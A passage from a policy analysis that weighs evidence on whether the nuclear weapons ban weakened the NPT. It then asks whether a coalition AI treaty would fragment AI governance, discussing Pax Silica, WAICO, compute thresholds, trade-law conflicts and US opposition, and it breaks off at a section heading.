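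These cases count against the prediction, but the absence of withdrawals is weak evidence because withdrawals are so rare. Only North Korea has announced one, in 2003. One departure in the 47 years before the ban implies about 0.2 departures in the nine years since, assuming a steady rate. If the ban had doubled that rate, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. If it had multiplied the rate by ten, the chance would be about 15%. An estimate based on a single event is very rough, but it suggests that the record is good evidence against the ban having made states much more likely to leave, and almost no evidence against a modest increase.

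### Inspections did not slip

Another prediction was that the ban would discourage states from adopting the Additional Protocol. Norwegian People's Aid counted 188 states without nuclear weapons at the end of 2025. Separating the ban's parties from the rest gives these figures:

| Safeguards in force | Parties to the ban | Other states without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 53 | 85 |
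| Comprehensive agreement only | 21 | 25 |
| No comprehensive agreement | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 74 | 114 |

Among the ban's parties, 72% have the protocol, compared with 75% of the others. This three-point gap provides little evidence about the ban's effect, because states chose whether to join, and those that did differ in many other ways from those that did not.

Between the ban's adoption and the end of 2025, states that are now parties or signatories to it brought ten Additional Protocols and six comprehensive safeguards agreements into force. Three parties, Guinea-Bissau, Palestine and Timor-Leste, were already subject to the ban's 18-month deadline for a comprehensive agreement, and all three complied. Norwegian People's Aid also credits the ban with the agreements of Benin, Cabo Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe, which finished theirs after signing the ban but before ratifying it. That is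 generous, because the NPT already obliged all six states to conclude these agreements, and some might have done so anyway. The three states that faced the ban's deadline are better evidence that it helped, though they are small states that nobody suspected of wanting a bomb.

Safeguards matter most in countries with nuclear facilities. Of the 64 states without nuclear weapons that have such facilities, ten lack the Additional Protocol. Malaysia and Venezuela are parties to the ban, and Algeria and Brazil have signed it. The other six, which include Iran, Saudi Arabia and Argentina, have done neither. The ban can hardly be the main reason that Brazil and its neighbour Argentina have not accepted the protocol. If governments were using the ban as an excuse to refuse the protocol, Brazil would be an obvious example, since it argued successfully for leaving the protocol out of the ban treaty.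 But Argentina, which votes against the ban, has also taken no step towards accepting the protocol.

Two states now illustrate the drafting gap in Article 3. Norwegian People's Aid, although it favours the treaty, reads the article literally, as leaving later protocols unprotected. On that reading, Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which brought their protocols into force in 2024 and 2025 respectively, could drop them without breaching the ban. Both still had them at the end of 2025.

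### Why the review conferences failed

The first of the three recent failures came in 2015, two years before the ban. When NPT members extended their treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also agreed, as part of the bargain, to a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2010 they agreed to hold a conference on it by 2012, which the United States then postponed without setting a new date. The 2015 review conference failed over a plan to revive it. According to Hamel-Green, the United States and Britain would not accept a plan that excluded them as convenors, because they expected the Arab states to go ahead even if Israel objected. Campaigners and sympathetic governments were already working towards a ban by then, so the 2015 conference does not show exactly how the NPT would have fared without one, but the dispute that ended the conference dated from 1995.

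Russia alone blocked agreement at the 2022 NPT review conference, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). It objected to text about its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant rather than to the ban, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The ban had been in force for a year and a half by then, and governments that resented it could have fought about it. Russia was one of them, having said in 2018 that the ban threatened the NPT's "very existence".

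The conference of April and May 2026 came closer to success than many had expected. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft early and cut it from 13 pages to eight to find wording everyone could accept. By the last day, the main obstacle was a paragraph on safeguards that ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

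The fourth revision of the draft still referred to the ban, according to the United Nations, although negotiators had by then removed criticism of the modernisation of nuclear arsenals, a reference to no first use, and a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The American delegate told the closing session that his government had been ready to join a consensus on that revision, even though it mentioned a treaty that the United States had called dangerous to the NPT six years earlier. Accepting the mention did not mean endorsing the ban, but if American officials had thought the ban was wrecking the NPT, they would probably have fought to remove the reference, as the nuclear powers fought over passages about their own arsenals.

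Governments also use the closing speeches to assign blame, and no speaker in the UN's summary blames the ban. The United States and Britain condemn Iran, Iran condemns the United States and its allies, and the European Union criticises Russia, North Korea and China. Russia complains of delegations that came to settle "political scores". Chatham House thinks another dispute might have ended the conference even without Iran. It lists the text on North Korea's weapons and on Zaporizhzhia as possible causes, but not the ban.

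Four of the nine review conferences before the ban, those of 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015, also ended without an agreed final document. If a conference fails about half the time, two failures in a row will happen about a quarter of the time by chance. Three in a row had never happened before, but the ban cannot have caused the first of the three, in 2015, because it did not yet exist.

One finding from 2026 fits the critics' account better. Elbahtimy (2026), who followed the last day in New York, writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the final draft met "widespread indifference" among many of the NPT's traditional supporters. The Swiss reviewers of 2018 had feared that the ban would make its members impatient with NPT compromises. But Elbahtimy attributes the indifference to late changes that removed or diluted much of what states without nuclear weapons wanted, and that many of them blamed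 on lobbying by the nuclear powers. One such change replaced the promise that nuclear powers would report on their progress with only a single round of discussion in a "private plenary".

Both explanations could be true. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all parties to the ban or signatories, said afterwards in a joint statement with Egypt that many states without nuclear weapons had shown considerable flexibility. They were also part of the large majority that kept support for the nuclear test ban in the draft despite American opposition. These states do not seem to have given up on the NPT. But Viet never asked the conference to adopt the text, so none of them had to say whether they would accept it.

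### Harder blocs, but for what reason?

The best evidence of harm is in how governments talk and vote. Hamel-Green found that the ban was already causing friction at the 2018 preparatory meeting. France said that the ban deepened divisions and could undermine the NPT by creating an "alternative and contrary standard", and Russia criticized it more harshly. The meeting's chair then wrote two paragraphs about the ban in his summary. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained that these paragraphs were unbalanced and left out how many states supported the ban. These disputes were about the ban itself, so they could not have happened without it.

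These arguments were fairly small, however. The American and British statements that Hamel-Green examined did not mention the ban by name, and a dispute over two paragraphs of a chair's summary did not stop the NPT's work. He also examined statements from one two-week meeting without comparing them with statements from before 2017, so his study cannot show whether the overall tone had worsened.

Hamel-Green, who sympathises with the ban, thinks it probably helped to revive talks at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that had been stuck for most of two decades. In 2018 the Conference agreed to set up working groups on nuclear disarmament and other subjects. His main evidence is that this agreement followed the ban, and he also argues that the nuclear powers would have looked bad if they had refused. Critics make the same kind of inference when they blame the ban for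 harming the NPT, and timing is no stronger evidence for his claim than for theirs.

Since 2018 the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution urging states to join the ban. Norwegian People's Aid classifies states as supporters, opponents or undecided, based on their latest vote and whether they have signed or joined. The undecided group shrank from 17 states in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025 supporters rose from 138 to 140, as Kyrgyzstan signed the treaty and South Sudan voted for the resolution, while opponents stayed at 44. A shrinking undecided group could be a sign of polarisation, but in that year both states that left it moved towards the ban.

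These votes are also about the ban itself, so nuclear-armed states and their allies would be expected to vote together. They do not show whether the same governments now cooperate less on other issues. A better test would be whether ban members and nuclear allies now disagree more than they used to on resolutions that the Assembly was already passing before 2017, such as those supporting the test-ban treaty.

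Attendance at the ban's meetings is a clearer case of blocs hardening. Three NATO members, Belgium, Germany and Norway, observed the first two meetings of the ban's parties but stayed away from the third, in March 2025. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Japanese newspaper report in which a NATO diplomat said the allies had consulted each other and decided not to go. Albania was the only NATO member to attend, and it left after the first day. Japan also stayed away, despite strong pressure at home after an organisation of atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize.

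The ban gave the allies something to unite against, but they did so only after years of attending its meetings as observers. By then their security had changed. Norwegian People's Aid, which would have reason to blame NATO's hostility, closely links their absence from later meetings to the tense situation in Europe. Sweden has moved furthest, from voting to adopt the ban in 2017 to opposing it as a NATO member. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains that reversal far better than anything in the ban.

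Harries's warning about American allies wanting their own bombs involves the same confusion of causes. Talk of acquiring nuclear weapons did grow in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea in 2025 and early 2026, so the outcome he feared has become more likely. But the immediate reason is doubt about American protection rather than the ban. Kuramitsu notes that France offered to discuss extending its own deterrent to European partners as the Trump administration floated changes to American guarantees. The ban's members had called nuclear deterrence illegitimate for years without producing any comparable debate in Poland or Germany.

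### The ban after its first Review Conference

The ban's members held their own first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then 101 countries had joined the treaty or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Growth has slowed, with only Ghana ratifying and only Kyrgyzstan signing in 2025. At the end of that year the total was 99, with 74 parties and 25 states that had signed but not ratified. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

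The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Member states agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and calls on all other states to join. The declaration also promises dialogue with states outside the treaty.

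Six months after the NPT review conference failed, the ban's members agreed on a full set of texts within a week, because every government that believes in nuclear deterrence was either absent or had no say. This is the separate track that the Swiss reviewers warned about. It would hurt the NPT if diplomats came to prefer the meeting where they can succeed, or if they brought the declaration's wording on deterrence into NPT talks and refused anything softer. Several ban members said they had been flexible in May, which is some evidence against the second possibility. The declaration is too recent to judge its effect, and the next NPT review conference is in 2031.

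Some of the ban's supporters are disappointed for a different reason. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the Review Conference, credits the ban treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear use and testing but tells the treaty's members that it has not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. It does not claim that the ban weakened the NPT.

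### Too many causes and only one NPT

The number of nuclear warheads available for military use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year the ban was adopted, and has risen every year since, to 9,745 at the start of 2026. This timing alone does not show that the ban caused the new arms race, and no one seriously attributes China's missile buildup to a treaty written by countries such as Austria and Mexico. The same caution applies to the NPT's troubles, which started before 2017 and have grown alongside several other developments.

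Many things other than the ban could have weakened the NPT. New START expired in February 2026, which left the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, France has announced an increase, and the United States has threatened to resume nuclear testing. Two nuclear-armed states have attacked the safeguarded facilities of an NPT member that has no nuclear weapons. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) puts most of the blame on the five recognised nuclear powers and argues that none of them can credibly claim to be meeting its disarmament duty. Kimball's organisation has campaigned for arms control for decades, so his conclusion is predictable. Chatham House has less of a stake and gives a similar account, adding that major powers increasingly prefer bilateral pressure to collective rules.

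The ban's effect cannot be isolated, because there is no second NPT whose members lived through the same wars and arms build-ups but never wrote a ban. Arms control between Washington and Moscow offers a rough comparison. The ban's members take no part in those talks, which have their own agenda and no consensus rule for outsiders to exploit, yet the talks collapsed over the same years. This suggests that hostility between the major powers was enough to wreck nuclear diplomacy without the ban. The ban may still have added to the NPT's difficulties, because a treaty with 191 members can suffer from problems that two rivals do not have.

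Slow damage to the NPT would be hard to detect. Elbahtimy argues that treaties draw their strength from political authority and from members' willingness to keep investing in them, and he rejects the view that failed conferences do not matter because inspections carry on. If he is right, the numbers of withdrawals and safeguards agreements would be among the last things to change. Earlier signs would include ban members sending smaller or more junior delegations to NPT meetings, or a government citing the ban when it turns down a compromise or an Additional Protocol. Another sign would be nuclear powers giving the ban as their reason for withdrawing a disarmament promise they had been ready to keep.

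The evidence is strong enough to reject the claims that the ban caused countries to leave the NPT in large numbers, lowered the inspection duties of the ban's members in practice, or was the issue that caused the review conferences to fail. It does not show whether the ban made some NPT members a little less willing to compromise or kept a few frustrated members from leaving.

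## Would it fragment AI governance when there is no central AI treaty to break?

Critics of the nuclear ban feared it would weaken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). AI has no comparable treaty. No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may become, and no international agency inspects data centres. If a coalition treaty fragments anything, it will be the loose collection of declarations and clubs that governments have built since 2019, its members' existing obligations in fields such as trade, or a possible future agreement between the United States and China.

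### What lawyers and political scientists mean by fragmentation

International law has no parliament to keep its rules consistent. Specialists in trade, the environment and human rights have written their own treaties, often with their own tribunals, and the same facts can fall under several of them. The UN's International Law Commission, a panel of jurists that advises the General Assembly, completed a study of the problem in 2006. One of its examples was the MOX plant, a British nuclear fuel factory on the Irish Sea. Ireland complained about the plant to one tribunal under the law of the sea and to another under a treaty on pollution in the north-east Atlantic. The European Commission then sued Ireland for taking the dispute outside the European Union's own court. The jurists nevertheless thought that overlap was a normal result of specialisation, and that judges could usually deal with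 it by interpreting the treaties so that they were compatible.

In the strict sense, two treaties conflict when a state that belongs to both can obey one only by breaching the other. The study also discussed a looser sense, in which obeying one treaty hinders the aims of another. Most complaints about the nuclear ban alleged this looser kind of conflict, and they are hard to settle because governments disagree about the NPT's main purpose.

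Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) limits any clash between the nuclear ban and the NPT. Unless a savings clause settles the matter, any two states follow the latest treaty they share.

Article 30 does not help a state that has made conflicting promises to different partners. Suppose Japan has promised the United States not to restrict a certain export, and then promises a coalition that it will. Both promises remain binding, so Japan has to choose which to break, and is legally responsible to the partner whose promise it breaks. The same would be true of any conflict between a coalition treaty and a duty owed to a superpower, because neither superpower would be a party to the coalition treaty.

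*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor, places international arrangements on a scale from one comprehensive regime to a scatter of unconnected bodies. A "regime complex" lies in between, with several loosely linked bodies working on the same problem and none in charge. The UN climate treaty, for example, existed alongside the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases, development banks, clubs of large economies and bilateral deals. Keohane and Victor argued that this could work better than holding out for a single comprehensive treaty, because governments could move at different speeds and revise one part without reopening the rest. They did not think every regime complex was good, and proposed judging them by qualities such as coherence, accountability and fairness.

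On this view, a coalition treaty would not harm AI governance merely by adding another body to a crowded field.

### From one institution or many to two camps

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied these ideas to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They used the history of environmental, trade and security treaties to argue that a central body would have more political weight and would be easier to take part in, since a small foreign ministry could follow one organisation instead of ten. But central bodies are slow to set up and hard to change. They also face a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules put states off joining and rules that everyone accepts tend to demand little. Cihon and colleagues thought that forum shopping could help or hurt, depending on whether states used it to get round a blocked forum or to escape good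 rules. They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for some time, and warned that locking in an inadequate central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

Governments have not built the central institution. A Chatham House study of why cooperation on AI has stalled finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on AI governance. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. In 2020, the alternative to centralisation was a patchwork that might coordinate itself. The patchwork remains in 2026, and its two largest new groupings are each led by a superpower.

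*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed discussion among officials and experts that Brookings co-hosted in July. Several participants worried that the American and Chinese initiatives together would encourage people to see AI governance as a choice between two sides. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new ones.

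In a coalition treaty, countries accept narrower membership in exchange for deeper commitments. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, that would do the most harm if a broad agreement were achievable and the coalition made it harder to reach. According to Chatham House, a broad agreement isn't achievable at present.

### Who belongs to what

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles and the declaration from Britain's Bletchley summit. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none. That count is now out of date because governments have since created groupings that reach well beyond the rich countries.

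The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, critical minerals and other inputs to AI. Its first signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Tanner and colleagues count ten more that joined around a summit in June 2026, including Germany and the European Union, for a total of 24. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists 25 members by August. Jacob Helberg, the American official responsible, called the grouping "very flexible" in IANS's *AI security* (2026). The projects he listed there were practical, such as a logistics platform for Panama's trade.

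At the June summit, 35 countries including the United States signed a separate statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to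 choose* (2026) put the number of signatories at 38 by mid-August. It was still 38 on 10 November, when EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had become the first founding member to ratify.

| Arrangement | Led by | Form | Latest count | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | United States | Non-binding declaration | 25 (August 2026) | Supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI infrastructure |
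| AI Opportunity Partnership | United States | Joint statement | 35 (June 2026) | Wider access to AI and pro-growth policy |
| WAICO | China | Treaty creating an organisation, not yet fully operating | 38 (November 2026) | Help for developing countries, governance and standards |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | Meeting series | Open to all 193 UN members | AI governance in general |

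Participants in the Brookings discussion described WAICO as mostly for show, with no Western members and few African ones. The point about African members is unfair, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African states among the original 29, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania have signed since. But the participants were right that WAICO's commitments are vague, and Pax Silica is no stricter about AI safety. In *Second table same ceiling*, Okhodjaev found no documented mandate for independent verification in WAICO or in either of the American texts. A coalition treaty that required companies to report incidents or submit to inspections would therefore do something that none of these groupings does.

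Most UN members have signed neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. Maps of a "new Cold War" that circulated online in August, with Pax Silica's signatories in blue and WAICO's in red, make the world look more divided than it is. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) noted that only Kazakhstan belonged to both. Pax Silica's 25 signatories are 24 states and the European Union, so the two groupings include 61 states, counting Kazakhstan once. About 130 UN members are in neither, or about 110 if the EU's signature counts for the EU members that haven't signed individually.

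### Another bloc, or a third position?

One answer is that a coalition treaty would worsen fragmentation by adding a third bloc to the two that exist. States would have more meetings to attend and another set of definitions to reconcile. A treaty that limited AI development would also conflict with the AI Opportunity Partnership. A government that signed the American statement in June and then agreed to strict limits on AI training would be breaking a political promise, though not international law, because the statement isn't a treaty.

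The opposite answer is that middle powers need a project of their own to avoid becoming clients of Washington or Beijing. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that developing countries should not have to choose between China's expanding diplomacy and American mercantilism, and notes that most want to deal with several powers at once. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) makes a similar case for South-East Asia, provided its governments organise themselves first.

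Whether the treaty would fragment AI governance depends partly on who joins. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan would probably need India to reach its population threshold. India is in Pax Silica, as are Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Brazil and Indonesia are founders of WAICO, and Canada has signed neither text. A treaty among all these states would be the only binding AI agreement to include members of both groups. A coalition of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia would be much easier to assemble, but it would mostly be Pax Silica without the United States, so China would have little reason to treat it as neutral.

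Some governments already hold a third position without a treaty. Kazakhstan does so by joining both sides' initiatives. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, told its parliament in September that it had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China. In the same reply, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said that ASEAN had no position on either body and that one-to-one comparisons of such initiatives were not very meaningful.

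*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives a theory of why this can work. Tran calls countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", which delay commitments, align with different powers on different subjects, and translate between rival sets of rules. Because the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI systems, a technically competent country that both trust can become useful as a certifier or go-between. Tran also warns that committing too early can tie a state to the wrong technology or to rules incompatible with those that eventually win.

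This supports some coalition treaties and counts against others. A members-only treaty with a respected testing body could make middle powers more useful as go-betweens, since they would have expertise that both superpowers might accept. A treaty that imposed sanctions on the superpowers would make its members parties to the dispute and remove the ambiguity that Tran considers an asset.

Neither kind seems likely to keep many states out of the existing blocs. Chatham House finds that middle powers care more about access to AI than about regulating it, and the blocs offer access. Many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues, while China offers developing countries training and infrastructure. A safety treaty supplies neither chips nor models, so most members would probably belong to a bloc as well as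 the coalition unless Washington or Beijing forced them to choose. This makes the hope of a third position look exaggerated, but it also weakens the charge of fragmentation, because a state that joins a safety treaty while staying in Pax Silica does not divide AI governance.

### One training run under two sets of rules

People often take different numbers in different rulebooks as proof of fragmentation. The computing used to train a model is measured in operations, or individual arithmetic steps. MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

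Suppose Germany, which is bound by the AI Act, also joined a coalition treaty that copied MIRI's limits, and a German company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would require Germany to forbid the run because it would be five times the limit. The same run would be half the size that triggers the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. Unless the European Commission designated the model as a systemic risk on other grounds, the company would owe only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

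The AI Act permits this model and the treaty prohibits it, but the two do not conflict, because the company can obey both by cancelling the training run. The Act sets conditions for selling a model in Europe and does not require anyone to train one. Similarly, a nuclear power could disarm without breaching the NPT, which allows it to keep its weapons.

| Size of run | MIRI's limits | EU AI Act | How to obey both |
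|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²³ | Allowed after a report to inspectors and their approval | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models | Do both sets of paperwork |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Ordinary duties | Do not train the model |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Extra duties, including evaluation and incident reporting | Do not train the model |

For the smallest run, the company would have to give the treaty's inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved, and prepare documents for the EU in a different format. That would be expensive and irritating, but companies face the same nuisance when they trade between countries with different product standards.

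Two texts truly conflict only if one requires what the other forbids. If the EU ordered companies to publish certain data and the treaty ordered them to keep the same data secret, no company that held the data could comply with both. The real texts come closest to this in their rules for models that already exist. The AI Act obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to reduce that risk, and the provider might want to do so by training the model further. MIRI's draft bans such post-training above 10²³ operations. If the fix needed more than that, the provider could breach the draft by making the fix or the AI Act by not making it. But it could instead withdraw the model from sale, find a fix that needs less training, or ask MIRI's proposed technical body for permission, since that body may authorise some specialised runs for safety purposes.

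### The conflict with trade law

A coalition's penalties would create a more serious legal conflict than its limits on AI. Under the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware to the United States and China until those countries joined. Both countries and nearly all the coalition's likely members belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the WTO's main agreement on goods forbids most export bans and quotas. A country in both the coalition and the WTO would therefore have promised the coalition to restrict its exports and promised the United States and China not to. In that case, Article 30 of the Vienna Convention leaves the country bound by both promises.

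The coalition could defend itself under WTO rules that allow governments to protect their essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could review such claims but left governments a good deal of discretion. A coalition would have to argue that a race to superintelligence is such an emergency. The argument is new, but governments that justify their own chip controls on security grounds would find it awkward to reject outright. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked judges since December 2019, so a losing government can stall a case by appealing.

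Fragmentation is a serious objection to coercive treaties. There is no central AI treaty to break, but there is a central trade agreement, and a broad embargo would strain it further. A members-only treaty that applied the same testing rules to domestic and foreign models would strain it much less.

### Definitions that outlive their drafters

A coalition treaty could do subtler damage by defining terms that later negotiators would find hard to change. The NPT, written in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That cut-off made sense at the time, but it has kept India and Pakistan outside the treaty ever since. India tested in 1974, so it could join only by promising to give up its weapons, and Pakistan is in the same position. The date is hard to update because an amendment needs the approval of all five recognised nuclear powers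 as well as a majority of the members.

Something similar has already happened with AI, on a much smaller scale. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California still adopted the same figure in SB 53, its law on frontier AI, because lawmakers needed a number and this one was familiar.

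Thresholds of this kind go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, the EU's threshold, would take 10²⁴, MIRI's threshold, in a little over two years. The nuclear ban took three and a half years to enter into force after its adoption. If an AI treaty with a fixed threshold took as long, by the time it took effect its limit would be nearly forty times too high for the systems its drafters had in mind.

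MIRI's draft agreement would let a technical body update most definitions unless a member of the executive council vetoed the change, and would let the body's director make emergency changes to key thresholds for up to 30 days. But a technical body can revise only what its treaty allows, and replacing a poorly chosen measure is harder than adjusting a threshold. A treaty based on the size of training runs would create inspectors, reporting forms and national laws that rely on that measure. If some other feature of AI systems turned out to matter more, negotiators would have to ask every member's parliament to start again.

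The more successful the coalition's treaty, the more its definitions would hamper an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries could ignore definitions that a dozen small states had adopted, but they would find it harder to ignore definitions in the laws of the European Union, India and Japan, where their companies want to sell. A critic therefore cannot consistently predict both that everyone will ignore the treaty and that its definitions will bind everyone later.

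Others will write early definitions even if the coalition does not. The EU and California already have. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members on AI governance and then bring that agreement to the UN. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) cites a Kazakh legal summary that lists common approaches to governance, standards and safety among WAICO's purposes. Later negotiators will therefore start from existing definitions whether or not the coalition writes any. The coalition's definitions would do net harm only if they were worse than the ones negotiators would otherwise have used, or incompatible with them.

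Copying also has advantages. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought incompatible methods of reporting AI incidents would make it hard to compare countries, and noted that New York and California had coordinated their definitions for that reason. MIRI's own draft takes its opening article from the NPT and its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its drafters did not have to invent either. Chatham House thinks durable rules for AI may come only after a crisis. Negotiators would then have little time and would probably start from an existing text and carry over its mistakes.

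## Would the United States and China retaliate or harden their positions?

A superpower that disliked a coalition treaty could retaliate by punishing the states that joined. It could also harden its position, becoming less willing to agree to limits on AI with anyone, including the other superpower. Either can happen without the other. The United States could put tariffs on Canada for joining and still negotiate with China a year later, or it could leave Canada alone and tell American voters that every AI agreement is a foreign plot. Retaliation mostly hurts the members, but hardening could hurt everyone if it prevented an agreement between the two countries that build the most powerful systems.

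### What Washington has already said

The US government rejected international control of AI before Conjecture and ControlAI published their plan. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). That autumn the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that this was the president's policy and that attempts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

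In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February and advised other governments to stay out of international schemes he saw as merely symbolic or as "a sacrifice of national self-determination". These objections cover most conceivable AI treaties, since any treaty strong enough to be more than symbolic would limit what a government may do.

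He objects to foreign and international control but leaves more room for domestic rules. In the same speech, he called regulatory frameworks necessary to earn public trust. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the United States also signed the summit's non-binding Delhi Declaration, along with China and the rest of the G7, after refusing to sign the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

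Washington has been less flexible abroad. A White House official said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). So American officials oppose new AI institutions even in a forum where the United States is a member.

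### An unsent letter to 35 countries

The nearest thing to an American threat over membership of AI groupings is a draft letter that Reuters reported on 14 August 2026, in an article republished by TechCentral. State Department officials had addressed it to the 35 countries that signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June. They wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica, the American supply-chain grouping, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed US official said that countries "can't have it both ways". The penalty would be exclusion from Pax Silica, whose members share investment opportunities in AI projects.

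American officials had been more relaxed in January. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said then that he did not want a "purity test" because "you would quickly run out of friends", according to Fortune. No AI safety treaty was involved in the change, which came after China founded WAICO, its own AI organisation, and Kazakhstan joined it three weeks after signing up to Pax Silica.

The draft's wording could still cover an AI treaty without the United States and China. Brookings notes that the draft never names China and that "duplicative" is broad enough to include projects unrelated to it. A treaty that restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to the United States would plainly conflict with Pax Silica, a partnership to secure American supply chains. Officials who wanted to object to a treaty on reporting AI incidents could probably find a reason, even though it would duplicate nothing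 in Pax Silica.

By 9 November the State Department had still not sent the letter, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article by Allen Alekeyev in The Astana Times. Kazakhstan remained in both groups and had suffered no obvious punishment. In October its main telecoms company signed an initial data-centre agreement with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia (RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*).

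The leak may have deterred other governments from joining WAICO. It gained no signatories between mid-August and November, and no second member of Pax Silica has joined. But the governments keenest on WAICO had already signed by the time of the leak, so it might have stopped growing anyway.

### What Beijing objects to

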